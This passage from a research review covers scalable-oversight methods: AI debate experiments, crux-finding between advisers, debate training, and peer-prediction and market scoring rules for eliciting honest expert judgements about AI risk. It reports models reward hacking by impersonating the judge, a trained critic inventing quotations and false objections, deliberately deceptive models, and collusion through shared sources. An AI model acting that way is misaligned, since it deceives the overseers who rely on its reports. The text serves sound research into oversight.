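| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the top row shrank to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. Five pairings are too few to show which of these differences matters, or whether both reflect more capable models.

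Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed every later speech, the judges in the three successful pairings gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. A principal who only wants help with a verdict could therefore ask for one independent critique and skip the rest of the debate. But these judges scored within three points of their critics, which suggests that they largely adopted the critic's view, and the experiment did not reward critics for misleading them.

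A reader of the post announcing these results objected that macro-F1 could favour debate. On an evenly balanced set, a judge who guesses at random scores 50 if they say "correct" half the time, but about 40 if they say it 90% of the time, and consultancy tends to produce judges who mostly say "correct". The researchers replied that plain accuracy had also risen, by about 11 points on each logic pairing and 7.6 on the stronger Qwen pairing.

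The reader's other objection was that a critic free to agree is more like an elaborate grading tool than a debater, and that research on overseeing AI should test real adversaries. The researchers accepted that their format isn't adversarial. Letting critics choose whether to agree makes their disagreement informative, but the experiment no longer shows what happens when a critic wants to deceive.

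Consultancy can also be too weak a baseline even when the adviser chooses its side. On maths problems that the researchers added later, the gpt-oss judge scored 75 with debate and 68 with consultancy. But it also scored 75 with the solution alone, so the critic only undid the harm of one-sided advocacy. In the three successful pairings in the table, debate also beat showing the judge the solution alone. On the logic puzzles, for instance, the Gemini judge scored 91 with debate and 72 with only the solution.

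### Searching for the source of the disagreement

A principal can also ask two experts to work out together why they disagree. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, built a procedure for this from methods of human mediation:

1. Two AI advisers answer a question independently.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the specific premise or step on which the two arguments part.
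3. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have taken five turns, and a weaker judge reads the exchange and answers.

The researchers tested it on 620 expert-level exam questions on which one adviser was right and the other wrong. One pair of advisers was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. On their own, the judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were right only about 20% of the time.

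| What the judge saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Each adviser's separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Joint search for the crux | 62.1% |

Choosing between the two advisers' answers at random would have scored 50%, so these judges learned almost nothing from the debates about which side was right. The joint search did better, but the judge contributed little, since the advisers nearly always reached agreement and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The more accurate adviser in each pair scored 64.6% before any discussion, so a principal who already knew which one that was would have done better by asking it alone.

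Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also depends on honest advisers. The judge was wrong more than a third of the time, usually because both advisers had settled on a wrong answer. A principal who sees only the final consensus would not know that one adviser had originally given the right answer, so the principal should keep both initial answers on record.

### Training debaters to win

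Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model with the debate reward. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's verdicts supply the reward. The model, comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice, who solved a competition-style maths problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remainder. The judge did not learn during training, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

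When Alice trained without Bob, she soon learned to exploit the judge. She inserted comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and 30% of the way through training she did this in about 90% of her solutions. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, a failure known as reward hacking.

With Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her for true answers. Her accuracy with Bob also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer who doesn't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't stop training in time.

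Training did not make Bob honest. Early on he often conceded that a solution was right, but later he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because he received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. Against a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened, he invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In early trials without a word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. They think that debaters will learn to exploit current judges unless something restricts them.

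Debate training thus improved the answers but made the criticism less honest. That may suit a principal who only wants a correct answer, but one who wants to know whether two experts really disagree would learn little from a critic that always objects. Kenton and colleagues report a similar pattern in a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues on easier maths problems, where accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

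The reward also trained Alice to ignore a prompt telling her to give wrong answers, and she reached about the same peak accuracy. Rebuttals helped more than in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. With the weakened judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique kept both the verdicts and her solutions more accurate.

An opponent might keep training from going wrong without helping the judge find the truth. It could act as a regularizer, which stops a learner from exploiting rare flaws in its score. A small experiment with pictures gives some support to this idea. The judge, a weak image classifier, saw only 4 of a picture's 36 squares. An adviser named what the picture showed and chose squares to convince the judge. The experimenters varied the adviser's strength by having it pick at random from a larger or smaller set of its best options, a technique called quantilization.

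At first, the judge had learned only from random squares. With this judge, a lone adviser at full strength was 3 to 23 percentage points less likely to name the right category than one that picked squares at random, depending on the set of pictures. When an opponent chose half of the squares, accuracy hardly fell, but it never rose more than 3 points above the level for random squares. Once the judge had learned from the squares that advisers choose, debate did not meaningfully outperform consultancy.

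This was a toy task with no spoken or written arguments. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary trials, a fixed critic gave no benefit, so a regularizer in their setting would at least have to adapt as Alice trains.

### Why training can miss the equilibrium

Training adjusts each model by small steps in the direction that would have raised its recent reward. Even in a very simple game, these steps can fail to reach an equilibrium, so a proof that honesty is an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

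Suppose Alice can hide a flaw in either of two sections of an argument, and Bob has time to search only one. Bob wins if he searches the section with the flaw. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses either section with probability ½. Now suppose Alice uses section 1 with probability ½ + *u* and Bob searches it with probability ½ + *v*. Bob then wins with probability ½ + 2*uv*, so training pushes him towards section 1 when Alice favours it, and pushes Alice away from section 1 when Bob favours it. With a step size of 0.1, each update changes *u* by −0.2*v* and *v* by +0.2*u*. Players who start near the equilibrium therefore circle away from it, and their distance from it, √(*u*² + *v*²), grows by about 2% at every step.

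Kenton and colleagues looked for such cycles by playing earlier and later versions of their model against each other, and saw no clear sign of them. Training can also fail because the reward gives a model too little guidance. For example, a model that never produces a good argument can't receive a reward for one.

That seems to have happened when Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate, in which one side breaks a claim into subclaims and the other gives each a probability. The questions were about long reading passages, and larger models judged whether each subclaim was true. Guan and Hou report that the training produced degenerate strategies that either exploit the estimator's weaknesses or convey no information.

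The measurements show that the prover did not learn to deceive the estimator, because it learned hardly anything. It barely changed during training, and its reward stayed mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% with no upward trend. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims above them, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

Guan and Hou blame this on a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and don't regard it as a refutation of the theorem. They think larger models alone would not fix the mismatch. But the main model had only about a billion parameters, and its prover was updated in only one of every five training rounds. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, but they too played only shallow debates. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator on the larger models' verdicts about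 individual subclaims, but the protocol is meant for cases where such verdicts are unavailable. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train, but doesn't show what a capable model would learn from it.

Even successful training may reach the wrong equilibrium, as with the two auditors who always say "above", or the equilibrium of a different game from the one in the theorem. When long or aggressive critiques sway the judge, they are part of Bob's best strategy, and more effective training would make him better at writing them.

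### From known answers to AI risk

Researchers can grade a verdict only if they know the right answer, so they use maths, code and exam questions. Parts of the threshold question resemble these tasks. For example, checking whether an exploit works on a given system is much like checking whether a program passes its tests, and a critic could help a regulator's staff do it. Elasky and colleagues recommend first measuring, on the kind of question being judged, whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. For cyberattacks, a principal could measure this using past tests whose results are now settled.

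Such trials cannot settle what the vague terms in OpenAI's definition mean. Kenton and colleagues warn that where no objective answer exists, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from ones that are only persuasive.

The debaters also differ from real experts. Most were copies of one model or came from the same family, had the same information and had nothing to gain from the decision. Jiang and colleagues paired models from different companies, but they kept only questions on which exactly one of the two models was right, so every disagreement involved a mistake. Two evaluators with different priors can disagree without either reasoning badly, and no experiment of this kind shows how a judge should treat them.

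Researchers don't have a known answer to the extinction question, so they could measure whether a debate changed people's minds but not whether it brought them closer to the truth. Good results in maths, where a judge can check each step, would be weak evidence that debate works on this question.

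## Scoring experts against one another when the answer stays unknown

When a principal has no outcome to score against and no judge able to check the arguments, it can use peer prediction rules, which score each expert by how its report relates to the other experts' reports. These rules don't need the answer, so the principal could use them today to pay for reports about extinction by 2100. But they work only if honest reports resemble each other because they reflect the truth.

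### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule pays two experts when their reports match, and it works well for easy tasks. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) gives the example of the ESP Game, in which two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. Players have labelled more than 100 million pictures this way. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) describes a 2013 pilot in which the US National Science Foundation had grant applicants rank each other's proposals. Applicants whose rankings differed from the group's put their own proposals at a disadvantage.

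For harder questions, experts can give matching reports without doing any work by calling every model "safe", like the two auditors who always said "above". Waggoner and Chen prove that when experts choose from a finite list of answers, every peer rule has an equilibrium in which the reports contain no information. Two common remedies they mention are making an honest equilibrium focal and checking a small share of the answers. Adding trusted people who always report honestly combines the two.

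Experts who start out honest can also reason their way to "always safe". One of Waggoner and Chen's examples fits a safety audit with three possibilities:

- The model is safe (probability 40%).
- It is dangerous in a way that only the first expert can detect (35%).
- It is dangerous in a way that both experts can detect (25%).

The first expert can always tell whether the model is dangerous, but not which kind of danger it is. The second expert honestly says "safe" unless they detect the danger, because a model that looks safe to them is safe 53% of the time. When the first expert finds a danger, there is a 58% chance that the second has missed it, so saying "safe" is more likely to match the second's report. The second expert can work out that the first will always say "safe", and will then do the same. Both now call every model safe, although 60% of the models are dangerous and the first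 expert can always tell which ones are.

Waggoner and Chen show that paying experts for agreement can at best elicit the answer that fits their common knowledge, meaning what they all know and know that the others know. This is enough for labeling a picture of a dog, but it is of little use to a principal who hires experts for what each of them alone knows.

### Subtracting agreement across different questions

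Experts who always say "safe" agree even when they are talking about different models. A principal can use this to detect them. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe a rule called correlated agreement. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Two experts answer the same batch of similar questions, such as whether each of 50 models is dangerous.
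2. The principal picks a question and gives the first expert a point if both answers to it match.
3. The principal compares the first expert's answer with the second expert's answer to a different question, and takes away a point if those match.
4. The first expert's score is the average over many such picks.

Suppose half the models are dangerous and each expert is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. They agree about the same model with probability 0.68, since both are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04. The table compares this with what happens under other strategies the pair could use.

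| What both experts do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Report the opposite of what they found | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Copy an irrelevant shared source | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If two experts are right with probabilities ½ + *a* and ½ + *b*, they score 2*ab* when both report honestly. If one expert's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the other's stays at 80%, the score rises from 0.18 to 0.24, so the rule rewards careful work as well as honesty.

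The subtraction also helps when one answer is much more common than the other. The auditor who started at 5% and then found "above" thought there was only a 36% chance that a colleague had found the same, so paying for agreement alone favoured "below". But the colleague says "above" for only 14% of other models, so the expected score is now 0.36 − 0.14 = 0.22 for "above" and −0.22 for "below". The same correction removes the first expert's reason to lie in the example with three possibilities.

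This works for the auditor because the colleague has the same prior. Suppose instead that one evaluator starts with a 50% estimate that a model is dangerous and another starts with 10%, and each runs a trial that is right 80% of the time. As before, a result of "dangerous" raises their estimates to 80% and 31%, so the first honestly reports "dangerous" but the second still honestly reports "safe". No single trial changes the second evaluator's verdict, so they honestly call every model safe and score 0, the same as someone who never ran the trial.

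The second evaluator could earn more by lying. When the trial result is "dangerous", they think the colleague will call this model dangerous with probability 0.38, compared with 0.26 for other models. Saying "dangerous" therefore earns an expected 0.12, while the honest verdict loses 0.12. The principal can avoid this by asking what the trial found, since the evaluators don't disagree about that. But the principal must then choose a prior to combine the findings into a verdict, and the evaluators disagree about the prior.

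*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) uses a similar idea to elicit probabilities. The method treats a randomly chosen colleague's report as an outcome that is sometimes wrong, uses reports on many questions to estimate how often it is wrong, and corrects the score for that error rate. If the colleague is wrong 20% of the time, the corrected loss can be 4/3 of the Brier loss against the colleague's answer minus 1/3 of the loss against the opposite answer. An expert who says 0.9 for a model that is dangerous then has a loss of −0.257 when the colleague is right and 1.077 when the colleague is wrong. The average is 0.8 × (−0.257) + 0.2 × 1.077 = 0.01, which equals the Brier loss against the truth.

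This method makes honesty a dominant strategy if there are enough similar questions and experts, the experts share a prior, and each expert uses the same strategy on every question. The principal also has to know whether "yes" is the right answer to more or fewer than half of the questions. Otherwise it can't tell honest experts from ones who all report the opposite of what they believe. On 14 sets of human forecasts, Liu and colleagues' scores matched the forecasters' real accuracy better than existing peer methods did.

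Most guarantees of this kind concern the average score, so a bonus for high scorers can break them. Zhang and colleagues discuss a rule that pays more for matching on a rare answer. If each expert finds "dangerous" on 10% of questions, a match on "dangerous" pays 10 and a match on "safe" pays about 1.1. Suppose two experts both find "dangerous" on the same 6% of questions. If both report honestly, each averages 1.56 per question and gets the top payment 6% of the time. If one instead always says "dangerous", that expert averages only 1 but gets the top payment 10% of the time. An expert who needs a top payment to win the next contract may therefore prefer to lie. Zhang and colleagues show that using the score as the probability of winning a fixed prize restores the incentive to be honest, although the added randomness makes it harder to tell careful experts from careless ones.

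Subtracting how often experts' answers to different questions match doesn't help when the experts copy a shared source. Suppose both call a model dangerous whenever its name has an even number of letters, which is true of half the models. Their answers match on every shared question and on half the pairs of different questions, so they score 0.5. Honest experts could score that much only if they were always right. Once one expert copies the source, an honest expert scores zero on average, because honest findings match the source only by chance.

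Liu and colleagues rule out shared sources of error by assuming that the experts' information is independent once the truth is fixed. They explain that if experts share some "side information", no mechanism can elicit truthful predictions without access to the truth. Two experts who are always right and two who copy the same irrelevant fact can produce the same pattern of reports, so a principal who sees only the reports has to pay both pairs equally. Real experts are more likely to copy a developer's safety report or the prevailing opinion in their field, and two AI systems may have learned the same mistake from the same training text.

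### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec published the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that needs only one question and can reward experts in the minority. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what share of the experts will give each answer. An answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares. The principal pays for the predictions separately, using a logarithmic rule that rewards accuracy.

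Suppose 30% of experts say a model is dangerous, but the whole group predicted, on average, that only 15% would. Experts who answered "dangerous" score ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69, and those who answered "not dangerous" score ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19. The minority scores higher because its answer is more common than the experts expected.

The rule rewards honesty because experts who share a prior should treat their own finding as evidence of what others found. Suppose there is a 35% chance that the model has a subtle flaw. If it does, 30% of experts notice the flaw, and if it doesn't, 5% wrongly think they have found one. Those who notice something should predict that 24% of experts will say "dangerous", and the rest should predict 12%. If the flaw is real, the average prediction is about 15%, far below the actual 30%. If there are many experts and the others answer honestly, the expected payments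 for an answer are as follows.

| | Says "dangerous" | Says "not dangerous" |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed a flaw | +0.32 | −0.12 |
| Noticed nothing | −0.46 | +0.01 |

Each expert therefore does best by being honest if the others are. But this assumes that the experts share a common prior, that the group is very large, and that their findings are independent given the truth. It also assumes that experts who give the same answer have the same beliefs about the others. Even then, honesty is not the only equilibrium.

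Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, list the probability that humanity will survive past 2100 among the questions that this rule and similar ones can handle. But much of the disagreement about that question comes from differing priors. Suppose everyone knows that 30% of experts have publicly argued that extinction is likely. All the experts predict 30%, so both answers score ln 1 = 0, and no one has a reason to be honest. If the other experts had underestimated this group at 15%, its answer would have scored 0.69 whether or not its members were right. A group that had all believed the same baseless article would score as much, as long as the other experts didn't know how many had read it. The truth serum rewards an answer for being more popular than expected, which indicates accuracy only when the experts' information explains the difference.

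### Knowledge that no colleague shares

All these rules work only if the colleagues' reports vary with what the expert knows. Suppose an engineer has seen the result of a safety test, and nobody else has any information related to it. Any given set of colleagues' reports is then equally likely whether the model passed or failed, so the same report earns the engineer the highest expected score in both cases.

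Under Waggoner and Chen's impossibility theorem, no rule that bases payments only on the reports can make honesty pay strictly more than dishonesty for every possible distribution of information among the experts. The theorem also covers experts with different priors, provided their best responses are well defined. A principal can always pay everyone a flat fee, but experts then neither gain nor lose by being honest.

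Every peer rule gives something up to avoid the theorem. The original peer-prediction method of 2005 requires the principal to know how the experts' information is related. The truth serum doesn't require this, but it assumes that their information is related in a particular way. Neither approach can reward an employee for being the only person to report a hidden failure. If the principal can get the test log, checking it will be more useful than any peer score.

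Experts may also avoid the work of investigating. Azrieli studies a principal who can't observe the truth or how hard the experts work. The experts share a prior, and each is right half the time with no effort and needs more effort to be more accurate. Azrieli proves that the cheapest way to get a given level of effort is to pay experts only when all their reports match.

Suppose the two possible answers are equally likely and being right with probability ½ + *e* costs an expert $5,000 × *e*². To get 80% accuracy from each of two experts, the principal can pay them $5,000 each when their answers match.

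- If both work, each expects $3,400 minus the $450 cost of the work, or $2,950.
- If one works and the other always says "safe", the one who shirks expects $2,500.
- If both always say "safe", each gets $5,000.

Neither expert gains by shirking alone, but both gain if they shirk together. Azrieli suggests that joint shirking may be hard to arrange if the experts can't communicate and neither answer is an obvious choice. In a safety audit, though, "safe" may well be the obvious choice. If the principal could pay according to the truth, the same effort would also cost less, an expected $2,400 per expert instead of $3,400.

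Azrieli finds that hiring many low-effort experts is a bad use of a principal's money. Ignoring cost, two experts who are right 87.5% and 62.5% of the time are more useful than two who are each right 75% of the time, and those two are more useful than three who are each right two-thirds of the time. Having experts monitor each other also costs more when they study different aspects of a problem. If one expert tests a model's cyber skills, the other tests its knowledge of biology, and the two abilities are unrelated, paying the experts for matching reports cannot motivate either of them.

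In this model, experts can have different priors and still report honestly. Each expert reports a finding instead of an overall verdict, so the principal can adjust each expert's payments to that expert's prior, regardless of the colleague's. But the principal has to know each prior, and an expert who expects to earn more by claiming a different one has a reason to lie about it.

### Language models that predict each other

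*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to score and train language models. The source is the model whose answer is being scored, and the target is another model that has answered the same question. A third model predicts the target's answer. The paper calls this third model the expert, but "predictor" is a clearer name here because the model may have much less knowledge than the models it scores.

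1. The predictor sees three earlier questions with the target's answers, followed by the new question. The software records the probability that the predictor gives to the target's actual answer.
2. The software repeats this, but also shows the predictor the source's answers.
3. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. The software goes through every pairing of source and target with every predictor, and averages each source's results.

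If the source's answer raises the predictor's probability from 20% to 50%, the source earns ln 2.5 = 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the source loses 0.69. Slides on the paper by Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to show why knowledge should help. A circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3 turns four times, though the obvious answer is three. Someone who knows the correct answer can guess that others will say three, but someone who believes it is three would not expect anybody to say four.

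The first theorem assumes that all the models, including the predictors, share a prior. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof uses the fact that altering an answer can't add information about what the other models know. In the example with two experts who are each right 80% of the time, honest reports score 0.066 on average, while always answering "safe" scores 0.

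However, the proof covers only strategies in which a model reports its own answer or alters it. Two models that copied the same irrelevant coin toss would each score ln 2 ≈ 0.69, about ten times as much as the honest pair, once the predictor had learned the pattern. Reversing every answer would give the same score as honesty. The theorem shows that honesty scores at least as well as any other way of using the models' own answers, but it doesn't rule out collusion through a shared source.

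The second theorem allows different priors. It assumes that the priors of the answering models and the predictors are independent draws from the same population, and that these priors don't differ too much. With *n* answering models and *m* predictors, the theorem requires

*m*, *n* ≥ (16(*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε*) × ln((*I*₀ + *L*₀)/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ*).

Here |*A*| is the number of possible answers. *I*₀ limits how strongly one model's answer can be associated with another's, and *L*₀ limits how much two priors can disagree about the probability of an answer. With probability 1 − *δ*, no model can then gain more than *ε* by being the only one to answer dishonestly.

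With the evaluators' priors of 10% and 50%, and trials that are each right 80% of the time, *I*₀ is about 0.45 and *L*₀ about 0.65. Since honesty earns only about 0.066, a useful *ε* would be 0.01 or less. With *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, the formula requires about 8,800 answering models and as many predictors. A step in the proof uses *ε*² where the theorem has *ε*, which would raise the number to about 1.6 million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a much smaller group might work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a principal who consults two laboratories and three academics.

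Under the theorem, an expert in a large enough group with varied and representative priors gains little from a lie designed for particular colleagues. This doesn't guarantee a reward for an unusual view, and an honest expert whose prior makes their answer less useful for predicting other answers can still score poorly. The slides list removing the shared prior as a question for future research. According to the slides, a model also has no incentive to report something only it knows. They propose a larger and more diverse group for both this problem and collusion, but describe these fixes as "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

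### Weak models scoring stronger ones

In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, about one-sixtieth the size. The questions came from a set of about 37,000 in fields such as maths, medicine and law, and the training used none of the correct answers. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, and it recovered more than when either SmolLM-135M or a 7-billion-parameter model rated the answers directly.

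This is encouraging, because the predictor was far too weak to answer many of the questions itself. But three of the four models that supplied the answers had no instruction to deceive, so most of the answers it had to predict were honest. The trainer also chose the preferred answers and adjusted one model towards them. This setup is a much easier test than a game in which every model learns to raise its own score and could discover how to collude.

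In the evaluation experiments, honest and deceptive versions of the same model answered the questions, and the researchers measured how well the scores separated them. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked better as the size gap grew, including when the answering models were more than 100 times larger than the predictor. Qiu and colleagues explain that a strong predictor can mostly work out the target's answer by itself, but a weak one depends on the source, so deception harms the weak predictor's forecast more and earns the source a lower score.

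A separate test on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters measured how strongly the scores correlated with whether answers were correct. A correlation of 0 would mean no relation and 1 would be perfect, although scores of this kind can't get close to 1 when each answer is either right or wrong.

| Size of the predictor or judge | Correlation, peer prediction | Correlation, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
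| 135 million parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest predictors, correct answers tended to receive lower peer scores than wrong ones. This fits the claim that peer prediction needs a gap, but it also shows that the method can fail badly without one. The theorems would not lead one to expect this result, because they assume a predictor that makes the best possible use of the source's answer, and for such a predictor greater ability would never be a disadvantage. The benefit of a large gap is an experimental finding about these models, and the incentive theorems don't guarantee that it will continue.

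The relation with size wasn't perfectly regular. A 360-million-parameter predictor gave the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model the higher score on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter predictor and a 7-billion-parameter model, the honest version scored higher on only 44%, which is worse than chance. When the predictor and the model both had 7 billion parameters, it scored higher on 77%. Size is also only a stand-in for knowledge, and a small language model reading exam answers differs from a regulator reading a report on an AI system more capable than any person. An honest expert's argument can't improve the prediction if the predictor can't understand it.

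Qiu and colleagues tested some of the obvious objections. The method still worked with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from different families, so it wasn't only rewarding similarity to a majority. It also worked on a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback, not from instructions to deceive. However, with a 7-billion-parameter predictor and four answering models, the deceptive models outscored the honest ones once two of the four were deceptive. A 360-million-parameter predictor mostly avoided this. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject: it was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in scientific subjects, which would mean the method works worst where honest disagreement about priors is most common.

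Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, also have language models score each other. Several models label a generated answer as correct or incorrect, and their reward grows with the determinant of a table that counts each pair's labels. For 100 questions, the two experts who are right 80% of the time would have counts of 34 and 34 for agreement and 16 and 16 for disagreement. The determinant is 34 × 34 − 16 × 16 = 900, while always answering "correct" gives 0. If both copy the same coin toss, the determinant is 50 × 50 = 2,500, so independence matters here too. The paper reports accuracy gains of over 10% over existing methods on several sets of exam questions. But its method keeps each model close to a starting policy that may already be truthful, so the gains are weak evidence about models that set out to deceive.

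### Markets that settle on their own prices

A market in which experts correct each other's forecasts normally needs an outcome to settle the payments. The principal could use the last forecast instead. Suppose an expert believes the probability is 0.3 and will lose money based on the squared distance between their report and the last forecast. Their best report is the average value they expect the last forecast to take. This average is 0.3 if the last forecaster has the same prior, knows everything the expert knows and reports honestly. New evidence may move the last forecast in either direction, but an expert who expected it to rise on average would already believe the probability was higher than 0.3.

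If forecasters have different priors, an expert scored against the last forecast should predict that forecast and ignore their own opinion. Suppose an expert believes the probability of extinction is 20% but knows that the last forecaster has heard all the arguments and will stay at 1%. The expert will score best by reporting 1%. Reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict another group's median forecast, can create the same incentive. The last forecaster also can't be scored this way, because there is no later forecast to compare theirs with.

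Osipov and Osipov propose a market for scientific hypotheses that settles by a random draw and includes a public chat. It has four rules:

1. Every participant starts with the same limited amount of play money.
2. The market closes only after a fixed period without trades.
3. A random draw then decides whether "yes" or "no" wins, and the probability of "yes" is the final price.
4. Participants can share any information in the chat.

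The organiser asks participants to trade as if the truth would decide the result, and to post their evidence in a form others can check. Afterwards, it can pay them real money in proportion to their winnings.

Their main example shows why the chat matters. Adapted to an AI test, it might concern a log that seems to show a model disobeying its instructions. There are three equally likely explanations: the model disobeyed, the test was misconfigured, or the log is corrupt. One engineer knows that the configuration was correct and another knows that the log is intact, so each puts the probability of disobedience at ½. If they report only these numbers, the principal can't tell that each has ruled out a different explanation. The engineers might not realise it either, and if they assumed they both knew the same thing, they would agree on ½.

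In the market, the first engineer can buy at a price of ⅓ and post proof that the configuration was correct. This raises the price to ½, for an expected profit of ⅙ per share. The second engineer can buy at ½ and post proof that the log is intact, which raises the price to 1. The principal now has the answer and the evidence for it. The market also works for an expert whose information nobody else holds, because sharing the proof makes the trade profitable.

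The argument works only if the other participants can verify the evidence and are unaffected by false claims. It also requires a common prior and enough participants without private information to return the price to the level the public evidence supports. Osipov and Osipov think several of these conditions can be relaxed, but say their arguments for this are not completely rigorous. They cite an earlier experiment in which participants tried to determine the order in which three genes activate each other. When participants had private information and could share it only through prices, the market failed to combine it in half the cases. When all the information was public, the final price was right every time. This result supports adding a chat, but the experiment didn't test whether people would share information honestly in a market that settles by a random draw.

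Only the participants' expectations tie the draw to the truth. If everyone expects the price to end at 0.9, it is reasonable to trade at 0.9 regardless of the evidence. Osipov and Osipov reply that a large group with limited budgets would be hard to coordinate, and that the principal can compare the final price with the evidence in the chat. For the threshold question, a developer may not be able to post its evidence, because proof that a model can break into hardened systems should not be shared in a public chat.

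On the extinction question, participants could read the same evidence and still disagree about the probability. Someone who thinks the probability is 20%, in a market that will close at 1%, loses money on average by buying at any price above 1%. They can explain their reasons in the chat, but an argument about priors isn't evidence that others can verify, so it may not move the price. The principal would then see a price close to the majority's view and would have to read the chat to learn that anyone disagreed.

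## Tournaments on AI risk with human forecasters

Researchers have applied some of these rules to the extinction question. They mainly use reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions that can't be resolved in time to pay the forecasters. The organiser recruits forecasters with good records, splits them into two separate groups, and pays each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median.

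### Predicting the other group's forecast

Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with an example in which three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, just as it is for two auditors to both always say "above". But 500 million is the only equilibrium if one forecaster always does the modelling, the other two know this, and everyone believes that all who do the modelling will reach the same answer.

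That belief amounts to a common prior. A more formal model in the same paper does without identical answers. Each forecaster obtains an independent, unbiased estimate of the true value. They lose *α* times the squared distance between their forecast and the truth, because they care about being right, and *π* times the squared distance between their forecast and the average forecast, because of the prize. Their best forecast is

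(*α* × best estimate of the truth + *π* × expected average forecast) ÷ (*α* + *π*).

Forecasters in this model know only their own estimate, so it is also their best guess at the average. They therefore report it honestly.

The result changes if everyone has also read the same published estimate. Suppose the published figure is 5%, a forecaster's own research points to 15%, and the two are equally reliable. An honest forecast is 10%. In the equilibrium for a large group, a forecaster who cares equally about the truth and the prize reports 8.3%, and one who cares only about the prize reports 5%. The others have read the published figure but not this forecaster's research, so the published figure is a better guide to their average forecast. Everyone can work this out, so they all give the published figure even more weight. Waggoner and Chen's result that paying for agreement elicits what forecasters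 know in common applies here too.

Karger and colleagues discuss several reasons forecasters might not answer honestly. Forecasters might expect the other team to be biased, put in too little effort, or coordinate their answers with a friend on the other team. To address these problems, Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people with strong records, rewarding good written reasoning, and keeping the teams anonymous. A forecaster might also ignore an obscure article, thinking that the other team won't have seen it. Karger and colleagues reply that if each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument applies to a public article that the finder shares with the team. It doesn't apply to a laboratory employee who has seen an unreleased test result, because the employee knows that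 the other team can't find it, however large that team is.

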